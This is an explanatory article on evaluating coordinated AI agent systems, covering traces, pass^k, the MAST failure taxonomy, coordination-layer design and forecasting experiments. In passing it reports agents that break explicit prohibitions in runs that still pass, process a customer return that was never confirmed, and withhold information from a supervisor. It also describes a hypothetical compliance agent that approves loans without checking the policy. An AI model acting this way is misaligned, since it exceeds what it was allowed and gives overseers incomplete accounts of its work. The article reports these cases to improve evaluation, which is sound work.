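# Evaluating coordinated AI agent systems by trace quality, recovery, auditability and human review cost

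## Coordinated agent systems and what model leaderboards measure

A coordinated agent system is two or more AI agents that work on one task under rules that divide the work and determine which agents share information. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a database query or a code interpreter, reads the results and acts on them. Some of these systems are large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train agent teams, cites one from the Chinese company Moonshot that runs up to 300 agents over 4,000 coordinated steps.

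Most public rankings of AI compare models one at a time, largely by the share of tasks each model solves. These rankings help people choose a model, but not choose between two teams of agents that run on the same model.

### One run, step by step

A hypothetical lender uses four agents to decide loan applications. The intake agent reads the application and extracts the applicant's income and debts. The risk agent estimates the chance of default, the compliance agent checks the case against the law and the lender's own policy, and the approval agent issues the decision. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, assigns work to the agents and combines their results. In other systems, the orchestrator is an agent too.

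A lender receives an application for a 20,000-dollar loan. The orchestrator starts the intake agent, which opens the applicant's payslips, finds an income of 4,000 dollars a month and sends a summary to the risk agent. Passing a task or result from one agent to another is called a handoff. The risk agent queries a credit bureau, gets no answer, tries again and reports a 4% chance of default. The compliance agent finds no objection, the approval agent approves the loan, and it appears in the lender's database.

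Each model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls the loop. The second call to the credit bureau could have come from the model or from a retry rule in the harness. Someone who sees only the final decision can't tell which.

The trace is the record of model calls, tool calls, messages and approvals in the run. Each timed operation in it is a span, with a link to the operation that started it. The failed call to the credit bureau and the retry are separate spans. Both link to the risk agent's span, which links to the orchestrator's, so an engineer can follow the links upward from a strange decision. Zhang treats an agent team's trace as a graph instead of a list because the work branches and joins. If the risk and compliance agents work at the same time, a chronological list mixes their entries and doesn't show that neither agent had read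 the other's report.

A trace can also misstate the result of a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### What a model leaderboard holds fixed

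To compare models fairly, testers keep everything else the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, describes an index of nine evaluations that gives every model the same tasks, prompting strategy and scoring rules, though a few settings, such as maximum answer length, depend on the model. In AA-Briefcase, the index's test of long office projects, every model works in the same harness, with one tool for running code and up to 500 turns per task. A high score means that the model does well on those tasks, in that harness, working alone.

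AA-Briefcase also doesn't measure whether errors carry over from one task to the next. Its tasks belong to simulated projects that last several weeks, and later tasks build on earlier ones. But the model does each task in a separate run, and in later weeks it may receive standard reference files in place of its own earlier work, so a mistake in week one can't affect week three. This is sensible for ranking models, since one early mistake would otherwise distort the rest of the comparison. For a chain of agents, though, whether errors pass from one agent to the next is one of the main things a buyer would want to know.

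In some rankings, the entries differ in more than the model. Each row in the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* is an agent variant, meaning a model in a particular harness with particular settings. The firm tests each variant on 322 tasks, with three attempts at each, and reports cost, token use and running time beside the score. If a safety refusal makes an agent switch to a different model partway through, the completed attempt counts like any other, so a row can contain two models. An agent variant is closer to what a buyer uses than a model alone, but the index still can't show how much of a product's score comes from its rules for dividing work and how much from its prompts or tools.

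Evidence is mixed on how much the harness affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the effect is large. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. Later comparisons found much smaller effects on average. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyzed scores across many benchmarks and estimated that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested agents on organizing scattered information and found that no harness changed the average score by more than 0.7 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points.

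Averages across models can hide large differences between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses across seven models, and none led consistently. For individual models, however, the gap between two harnesses ranged from 14 points in favor of one to 9 points in favor of the other. The choice of model probably matters most for task success, but the harness can also matter, and its effect on a given model is hard to predict. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rules between agents. Two harnesses with equal task success may also differ in how useful their records are and how they fail.

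Benchmarks for agent teams still mostly measure what model leaderboards measure. Zhang found that most of those in use by May 2026 reported only task success. A team can raise its task success score by starting more agents and trying the task many times in parallel, without coordinating any better.

### Task success and repeated attempts

Task success is the share of tasks whose final result passes the benchmark's check, and the check can be strict. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. Each task has several checks $c_i$, worth 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and the verdict on an attempt is their product:

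$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m$$

One missing refund, or one change to the wrong customer's record, makes the whole attempt a failure.

A single success leaves open whether the system would succeed again on the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the probability that all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. If testers run a task $n$ times and $c$ attempts succeed, the estimate is

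$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeds. With nine successes in ten attempts and $k = 3$, it is 84/120, or 70%.

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so it rises with $k$ while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits work where a failed attempt does little harm, such as writing code that automatic tests can reject. It suits lending decisions poorly, because a lender can send an applicant only one decision.

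Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The probability of an unbroken series is then $0.9^k$:

| Attempts at the same task | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 20 | 12% |

This arithmetic assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the system. Another system might always solve 90 tasks out of 100 and never solve the other ten. Its single-attempt success rate is also 90%, but its pass^k stays at 90% however large $k$ is. So testers can't work out pass^k from the average success rate alone and have to repeat the tasks.

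Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and solved 47.53% of tasks on all 20 attempts, a measure called pass^20. If all tasks had been equally hard, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. The tasks it solved every time accounted for about seven tenths of its successes. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.37% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 17.60%. The gap between the two models was therefore about nine percentage points on single attempts and thirty on pass^20.

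Model leaderboards make little use of pass^k so far. Artificial Analysis generally scores models by their average result per attempt, even when it runs several attempts, and applies pass^5 to one test outside its main index. Pass^k also still measures only results. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can process a return the customer never explicitly confirmed, against the store's policy, and still leave the database in exactly the right state. An agent that did this on all twenty of its attempts would get a perfect score.

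### The coordination layer

Separating a team's rules from its members helps in studying how the team reaches its results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) divides a system into three layers. The information layer holds the data, tools and retrieved documents that any agent can use. The agent layer holds the agents, each typically a call to a language model with instructions for its role. The coordination layer holds the rules for how agents interact, which refer to each agent only by its inputs and outputs, regardless of the model it uses. A tester can then vary one layer while keeping the other two fixed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did this by running one model in five configurations on prediction-market questions.

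Their definition of the coordination layer has seven elements. The examples come from the loan system.

| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Which agents exist, and the form of their inputs and outputs | The risk agent receives an income summary and returns a probability of default. |
| Message paths | Who may send messages to whom | The compliance agent may write to the approval agent but not to the risk agent. |
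| Decision authority | Which agent, or which vote, settles each kind of decision | The compliance agent can block a loan; the risk agent can only advise. |
| Timing | Whether agents act on receiving a message, in rounds, or independently | The risk and compliance agents both start when the intake summary arrives. |
| Aggregation | How separate outputs become one result | A loan needs a default estimate below 5% and no objection from compliance. |
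| Stopping | When the run ends | The run ends with a decision or after three rounds of questions. |
| Failure handling | What follows a timeout, a malformed output or a lasting disagreement | If the risk report is unreadable, the orchestrator asks for it again, at most twice. |

Message paths and decision authority are easy to confuse. Two systems can send the same messages between the same agents and differ only in whether the compliance agent's objection binds the approval agent, and a diagram of boxes and arrows would look the same for both. Failure handling is often missing from the diagram, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that developers usually leave it implicit.

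Much of the vocabulary for coordinated agents comes from computer science work on how separate programs exchange messages, which long predates language models. Some of that work's assumptions don't hold for language models. The same input can produce a different output each time. Messages are ordinary prose, so the receiving agent can't rely on getting the expected format. Meaning can also drift over several handoffs without an obvious error at any one of them. For example, an income of "about 4,000 a month, with overtime" becomes "4,000 a month" in the next summary and "a stable salary of 4,000" in the one after that.

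The layers overlap in real products. Claude Code, for example, lets a lead agent start other agents and collect their results, so part of the coordination layer sits inside the harness. A handoff determines which agents communicate, but passing more documents in it also changes the next agent's context.

### Two loan systems with the same score

Suppose the lender has two versions of its system, A and B. Both use the same model and the same four agents: intake, risk, compliance and approval. In both, every agent can open the same application files with the same tools. The lender runs each version once on 1,000 past applications for which its experts have settled the correct decision. Each version decides 900 correctly.

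The two systems differ only in their coordination layer. In system A, the risk and compliance agents work at the same time without seeing each other's reports, and every handoff lists the documents it is based on. An objection from compliance blocks the loan. If a report is missing or unreadable, the orchestrator asks the responsible agent for it again. In system B, the agents work in a fixed order, and each passes on a short summary of the case so far. The approval agent alone decides and may overrule compliance. If a report is missing, the run continues without it.

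System A sends more material between agents and spends time on repeated requests, and it got no more decisions right than System B on these 1,000 applications, though its design may look more careful. A model leaderboard wouldn't distinguish the two systems, since they contain the same model. A ranking by task success would list them as tied at 90%, even if they each got an entirely different set of 100 applications wrong.

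The following sections use four properties to measure differences that the equal scores don't show. Trace quality is how well the agents work together in the recorded run, for instance by passing on what the next agent needs. Recovery is the ability to reach a correct result after an error has entered the run. Auditability is whether the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what happened, whether it followed policy and who was responsible. Review burden is how much of the output people must check, or how long they must spend checking it, to keep the remaining errors within a stated limit.

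## Failures that a task-success score leaves out

In one recorded run, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address as the username. The phone agent had opened the app's documentation, which specifies the account's phone number as the username. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, the logins kept failing, and so the task failed. This run gets a task-success score of zero, the same as if the app had been out of service.

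The example comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used classification of such failures.

### How the MAST study classified failures

The researchers began with traces from five open-source agent systems working on programming, mathematics and app-use tasks. Expert annotators read more than 150 of these traces, which took each annotator over 20 hours, and noted what went wrong, without using a fixed list of categories. They then merged their notes into failure modes.

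To test whether the modes were clear, three annotators separately labeled the same five traces. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The agreement score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators scored a poor 0.24 in the first round. After rewriting the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces each. Later papers quote the average, 0.88, which is strong agreement but is based on only ten traces.

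A language model did most of the labeling. With definitions and examples in its prompt, OpenAI's o1 reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked about 83% of the failures it found. The April 2025 edition of the paper covers about 200 traces and a later 2025 edition covers more than 1,600, from seven systems. Both use the same 14 failure modes in three groups. The table shows each mode's share of all failure labels.

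| Group | Failure mode | April 2025 edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Repeating steps | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| | Departing from the task's requirements | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| | Departing from the assigned role | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
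| | Not asking for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| | Checking wrongly | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The failed login is a case of withholding information, one of the rarest failure modes. Repeated steps are the most common in both editions, followed by actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. Differences of a point or two in this table probably mean little, given the annotator model's error rate.

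### What the 37% and 79% figures count

Later papers quote two different figures from the April edition of the MAST paper as the share of coordination failures. The lower figure, 36.94%, counts only inter-agent misalignment. The higher figure, 79%, also includes specification issues, which make up 41.77%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, avoids this confusion by reporting specification issues (about 42%) and inter-agent misalignment (about 37%) separately. In the later edition of the MAST paper, inter-agent misalignment accounts for about 32%, and the two groups together account for about 77%.

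Both figures are shares of the failure labels, not of runs. One run can contain several failures, and the percentages would add up to 100% even if most runs succeeded.

The groups also correspond only loosely to coordination failures. The largest failure mode under inter-agent misalignment is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, which it can do while working alone. Without that mode, the group's share in the April edition falls from 37% to 23%. Specification issues are just as mixed, since an agent may repeat a step because the designers fixed a rigid order of turns or because the model lost track. Sorting failures by how they look doesn't establish their causes, so the 79% isn't evidence that the models themselves were good enough.

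An experiment in the same paper is better evidence that design matters. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, while keeping the model and the user's prompt fixed. ChatDev already had reviewers, but they often checked little more than whether the code compiled, and they had passed a chess program that accepted illegal moves. Adding a check of the program against the task's overall goals raised task success by 15.6 percentage points. In a separate version, clearer role descriptions raised it by 9.4 points, but success stayed low even with these changes.

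### Old failure rates and newer models

Another often-repeated result, that multi-agent systems fail 41% to 87% of the time, comes from benchmark runs of six systems with GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, instead attributes the range to "production frameworks" and also says that humans annotated all 1,600 traces. The lowest rate, 41%, is for AG2 on olympiad problems, and the highest, 86.7%, is for AppWorld's agents on a test of app use. Most of the systems ran on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The models are also old, so the range is weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

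Failures between agents persist with newer models. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different person or organization and held documents that the others couldn't see. Agents often finished without contacting the agent that had the information they needed. One antitrust report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent held it and nobody had asked for it. No agent in any trace went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

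This setting is harder than the lender's, where all four agents work for one company and open the same files. Shekkizhar and colleagues also designed their scenarios to diagnose failures, so their results don't update the 41–87% range.

In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent holds part of the information the team needs. The most common failure, at 37.2%, was submitting an answer too early. One agent answered after contacting 28 of 100 agents and got 208 instead of the correct 114. In another 29.9%, the agents communicated actively but didn't agree on an answer.

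Other failures have less to do with coordination. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) traced 1,440 failed checks on software that agent teams had written from scratch. Missing features and incomplete logic accounted for 56% of them. Another 11% were cascades, in which a broken prerequisite made later checks fail. If one agent broke an agreed interface, another could lose credit for correct work, and a developer relying on a task-success score would then look for the fault in the wrong agent.

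### Correct answers that the team didn't choose

A team can also fail when one of its members already has the right answer. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and the majority decided. At least one agent was right on 95.5% of the questions, but the team's final answer was right on 87.4%.

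Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, a benchmark that injects MAST failures into agent workflows, interpret this gap as about eight points of correctness that the orchestration discards. Much of this loss would probably have been hard to avoid. The team got 25 questions wrong, and in 16 of those at least one agent was right. In 11 of the 16, only one agent was right, so its answer could win only if agents that had answered differently voted for it. Some of those lone correct answers may have been guesses, since the questions are multiple choice. On the other five questions, worth 2.5 points, the team chose wrongly even though two or more agents were right.

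The 95.5% is therefore a ceiling that a team could reach only if it had a reliable way to tell which agent to believe. The team did no worse than its best member, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 85.9% alone. That is three fewer correct answers than the team gave, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

Still, some losses look avoidable. One question was how many of six stars a telescope instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered two, because the bright star Canopus would overload the detector. The other three agents answered three, and the team chose Gemini's answer. When explaining the choice, the team even praised Gemini's analysis for recognizing that Canopus would overload the detector.

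The voting rules influenced which answers won. When agents could see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won on 67.8% of questions, up from 54.1%. When they could see who had written each answer, ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. The models were the same throughout, so these differences came from the coordination layer alone.

### How much runs of the same system differ

The studies so far mostly examine runs that failed. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, instead ran 12 agent systems at least 20 times each and compared the traces in pairs. Their first measure takes the set $E$ of distinct links between agents that a run used and divides the links two runs share by all the links in either:

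$$J = \frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}$$

The second measure also depends on order. It is the length of the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both runs, divided by the length of the longer run. Suppose the lender's orchestrator calls intake, risk, compliance and approval in one run, and swaps risk and compliance in the next. The runs use the same links, so the first measure is 1. Only three of the four calls can be matched in order, so the second is 0.75.

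The 12 systems averaged 0.86 for links and 0.65 for order, meaning that agents mostly contacted the same partners each time but in a varying sequence. A travel-planning system whose agents take turns in a fixed order scored 1.0 on both. A changed order may be harmless when agents work independently, but it matters more when each agent reads the previous one's summary, because a different agent then frames the case for the rest.

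Ma and colleagues ran three designs on the same tasks with six models to compare the effects of design and model. CRAG retrieves documents and checks their relevance, Plan-and-Execute writes a plan and revises it as it goes, and LATS searches through alternative solutions.

| | CRAG | Plan-and-Execute | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost per task | $0.0010 | $0.0126 | $0.0101 |
| Average processor use | 9.7% | 0.07% | 1.36% |
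| Similarity of call order between models | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Design affected resource use more than the choice of model did, and the model made almost no difference to memory use. CRAG was also more accurate than Plan-and-Execute (70.6% vs. 48.3%). But CRAG was built for retrieval tasks, and the models were small, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the ranking may not hold for other work or stronger models. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of coordination from those of prompts and chance, which requires a different kind of experiment.

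About three quarters of the failures in MAESTRO were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error message. The other failures included several Plan-and-Execute runs in which one agent found the correct answer but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A judge given only the run history may wrongly count these runs as successes because the correct answer appears in it.

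### Whether a better outcome measure would be enough

A skeptic could accept all this and still want to score only outcomes. If two systems decide equally well, at the same cost and with the same consistency, the lender has no reason to care how their agents talked to each other. On this view, testers need better outcome measures that repeat each attempt and check everything the run changed. Scoring the process could even do harm by penalizing unusual methods that work.

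Good evidence supports part of this objection. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 500 agent debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Several kinds of error were as common in these debates as in failed ones.

| Error in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
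| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

A score that subtracted points for every reasoning error would give a buyer no information about which debates succeed. Repeated steps, MAST's most common failure mode, are nearly as uninformative. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that carry out investigations, and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Even the large differences in the table follow partly from how the labels are defined, because a debate that keeps a wrong framing to the end will seldom reach the right answer. Such labels help a developer find what to fix, but they add little to a ranking.

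The objection is weaker when the result is right but the agent's conduct was wrong. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counted the passing runs in which an agent had broken an explicit prohibition. With GPT-5-nano, this happened in 10 of 64 passing runs for a single agent and 9 of 68 for a team. With Gemini 3 Flash, it happened in 3 of 121 for a single agent and 1 of 83 for a team. Across four models, 6.5% of passing single-agent runs and 5.1% of passing team runs included a violation, so coordination doesn't seem to be the cause, but a success score doesn't show these violations for either single agents or teams.

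Adding the prohibitions to the outcome check, as the skeptic might propose, works only if a violation shows in the final state, such as a wrong refund in a database. The check would miss an agent that disclosed a confidential figure in a message before producing a correct report, or the τ-bench case in which an agent processes a return the customer never confirmed. Testers can detect those violations only by reading the trace, and an outcome check that includes the trace is already measuring the process.

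An agent can skip a necessary check without lowering the system's task-success score if the test happens to contain no case that the check would catch. Suppose that one loan application in 500 breaks a lending rule, and that the lender's compliance agent approves every application without opening the policy. A test of 300 applications has a 55% chance of containing no such violation ($0.998^{300} \approx 0.55$), in which case the score is unaffected. A reviewer could see from the trace of a single run that the agent never opened the policy.

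*Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification in 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 50% of those with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In failed runs the figures were 66% and 94%, so this error, unlike repeated steps, distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. Testers could also expose a missing compliance check by adding applications that break the rule, but only for rules they think to test.

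The objection is strongest when a check covers nearly everything that matters. If a proof-checking program accepts a mathematical proof, the proof is correct no matter how many agents argued over it or how poorly they reasoned. Lending is different because the lender knows the correct answers only for its test cases. It may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

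## Separating the effect of coordination from the model, the information and chance

A team of agents can outscore a single agent for reasons largely unrelated to coordination. The team may use a stronger model, have more information, use more computation or have a lucky run. A developer who credits the team's coordination rules for a gain that came from an extra database may build four agents when one agent with the database would have been enough. Testers can easily rule out the model as the cause by using the same one throughout, but the other explanations are harder to rule out.

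### How added agents bring added information

Suppose the lender replaces the single agent that decided applications with four agents, and the share of correct decisions rises from 85% to 90%. The new risk agent queries a credit bureau, which the single agent couldn't. The five-point gain could come from dividing the work, from the credit reports or from both.

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) use decision theory to model a network of agents. Evidence enters from outside, for example as a document or a database result. The agents exchange messages about it, and the last agent decides. They prove that no such network can do better on average than one ideal decision maker with the same evidence, because that decision maker could carry out every agent's step alone. Messages between agents can omit some evidence, but they can't add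 new information about the case.

An added agent can still help if it brings in new evidence, gets more of the existing evidence to the agent that decides, or makes a check that the others haven't made. Ao and colleagues tested this on eight scheduling problems. A planner that saw only short reports on the available resources solved five. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could open the full records got all eight right. Ao and colleagues calculated that the planner's answers were already the best that the reports allowed, so more reasoning about them would not have helped on average.

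The theorem compares teams with an ideal decision maker, and a language model isn't one. A model can misread a payslip, and a second agent that reads the same payslip may catch the mistake. The theorem therefore limits what any team can achieve with given evidence, but it doesn't show that one model will do as well as a team.

The consequence for testing is that a comparison can't separate the two effects if both the architecture and the information change. In simplified form, the tester observes only a sum:

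$$\text{observed gain} = \text{effect of coordination} + \text{effect of information}$$

A five-point gain could come entirely from the new rules, entirely from the added information, or from information that raised the result by eight points while the rules lowered it by three. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov quote Ao and colleagues' conclusion that "any observed gain may reflect added information rather than improved delegation." The lender could separate the effects by giving the single agent access to the credit bureau and running the test again.

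### Five sets of rules with the same information

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed their prediction-market experiment to hold information fixed. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of how likely the event is. The experiment used 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, on subjects such as politics, sports and economics. The outcomes became known between October 2025 and April 2026, after the training cutoff of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the model couldn't have memorized them.

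The five configurations used the same model and settings, the same questions and tools, most of the same prompt, and the same limit of 1,500 tokens per response. Only the coordination rules and role instructions varied. The tools supplied the market's details and price history. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov switched off web search because different searches would have given the configurations different information.

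| Configuration | How it produces a forecast |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | Three agents forecast separately, and the system averages the results. |
| Debate | Three agents read one another's forecasts and revise their own over two rounds. |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among three specialists and combines their answers. |
| Pipeline | One agent researches, a second analyzes and a third forecasts. |
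| Consensus | Three agents revise until they are within five percentage points of one another, for at most three rounds. |

They let total computation vary because the coordination rules determine it. A pipeline passes a growing set of notes through three stages, so it uses more tokens than an ensemble of three agents that see only the question. An equal token limit would have cut the pipeline short or padded the ensemble, and the test would no longer have compared the original designs. But without that limit, a better score could come from more computation instead of better rules.

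### Two kinds of forecasting error

The experiment measures forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$$

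UNC, or uncertainty, depends only on the questions. If a share $\bar{y}$ of the events happen, it equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which is highest when half of them do. To find the other two parts, a tester groups the forecasts by stated probability. REL, or reliability, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events in the group that happened. Lower is better, despite the name. RES, or resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share $\bar{y}$. It is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

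For example, Ana and Ben forecast the same 40 events, of which 20 happen.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First group of 20 forecasts | Says 90%; 15 happen | Says 70%; 14 happen |
| Second group of 20 forecasts | Says 10%; 5 happen | Says 30%; 6 happen |
| UNC | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| REL | (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225 | (0.70 − 0.70)² = 0 |
| RES | (0.75 − 0.50)² = 0.0625 | (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04 |
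| Brier | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Their scores are equal, but Ana is overconfident and Ben isn't. Ana is also better at telling which events are likely. Someone who read her 90% as 75% and her 10% as 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, better than Ben's.

### What the market experiment found

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down predictions of REL and RES for each configuration before the experiment. UNC was 0.249 for all five configurations because they answered the same questions.

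| Configuration | Brier | REL | RES | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

None of the agents beat the market price, which scored 0.152. They could see the price but not the news, so they had little information to add.

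Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of their five predictions as upheld, those for the ensemble, debate and consensus. The ensemble had high resolution and a moderate calibration error, as they expected. Debate and consensus had the lowest resolution, which fits the idea that pressure to agree removes useful differences between agents. They expected the orchestrator to have a low calibration error, but it had the second highest. They predicted only that both measures would depend on the first stage for the pipeline, so either a good or a bad result would have fit the prediction.

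The count of three is generous. Part of the prediction for consensus was a very low REL, measured against the value on which the agents converged, but its REL was the highest of the five. The prediction for debate was about changes from round to round, but the published figures cover only the final forecasts.

The predicted failures appear in the questions on which the configurations disagreed most. The market probability that the actress Renate Reinsve would get a Best Actress nomination was 87%. Four configurations estimated 83% to 87%, while the consensus agents started from different estimates and settled on 35%. Reinsve was nominated. On a football bet about which the agents had no useful information, four configurations answered 50% and the pipeline answered 25%. The pipeline's last agent seems to have treated the earlier stages' empty analysis as evidence.

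The ranking could be due to chance. Five configurations make ten pairs, and with ten comparisons there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by ten, giving 0.005. The smallest p-value was 0.075, for consensus against the orchestrator, so no pair met even the uncorrected threshold. Resampling the questions gave somewhat stronger evidence that consensus was worse than three of the other configurations, but these differences weren't significant after correction either.

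Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the gaps between consensus and the rest would take about 390 to 480 questions, if the true gaps are as large as the observed ones. Most other pairs would need 1,100 to 2,500. The ensemble and the orchestrator were so close that telling them apart would take over a million questions.

The cost differences are much clearer. The pipeline cost 3.6 times as much as the ensemble and scored only 0.006 higher, a difference that may be due to chance. The orchestrator and debate cost two to three times as much as the ensemble and scored slightly worse. Some of the cost difference depends on the software, since a harness that stored repeated text could lower the orchestrator's cost without changing its rules. The token accounting is also unclear, because the paper reports that no configuration reached the safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question,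 yet all five averaged more than 15,000.

### Score gaps when coordination is inactive

Each configuration in the market experiment answered each question once, so we don't know how much its score would change on a second run. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured how much scores change between runs on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

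The original plan was to compare two ways for agents to learn from earlier failures. Both stored the last three tool calls of a failed attempt. In the "pull" design, the agent received a summary of these calls at the start of its next attempt. In the "intercept" design, the harness added a warning whenever the agent repeated one of them. A third set-up had no coordination. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, and the agent tried 100 tasks twice in each set-up.

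On the first attempt the store is empty, so intercept has nothing to warn about and should perform exactly like the set-up without coordination. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy confirmed this by reading the code and by comparing a sample of opening requests byte for byte. The set-up without coordination nevertheless did better. It succeeded on 21 tasks where intercept failed and failed on 11 where intercept succeeded. The other 68 tasks were ties, which cancel out:

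$$\frac{21 - 11}{100} = +10 \text{ percentage points}$$

A second run of the whole experiment produced 13 wins, 13 losses and 74 ties. The two set-ups had the same average, although their results differed on 26 tasks.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy set the models to their least random setting, but the service doesn't guarantee identical answers. If the simulated customer phrases one sentence differently, the rest of the conversation can change.

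A larger gap was more misleading, because a paper could easily have reported it as a finding after the first run. In that run, pull beat intercept on first attempts by 18 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.012. In the second run, pull was 3 points behind. Over both runs it led by 7.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +15. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy withdrew their earlier explanation of the gap.

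### Counting only the attempts that coordination could affect

To keep this noise out of comparisons, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose coordination-active pass^k, which is pass^k calculated only on tasks where the agents' shared store already held something when the counted attempts began. With two attempts per task, this is the success rate of the second attempt on tasks where the first failed. When comparing two set-ups, they use only the tasks that both failed on the first attempt.

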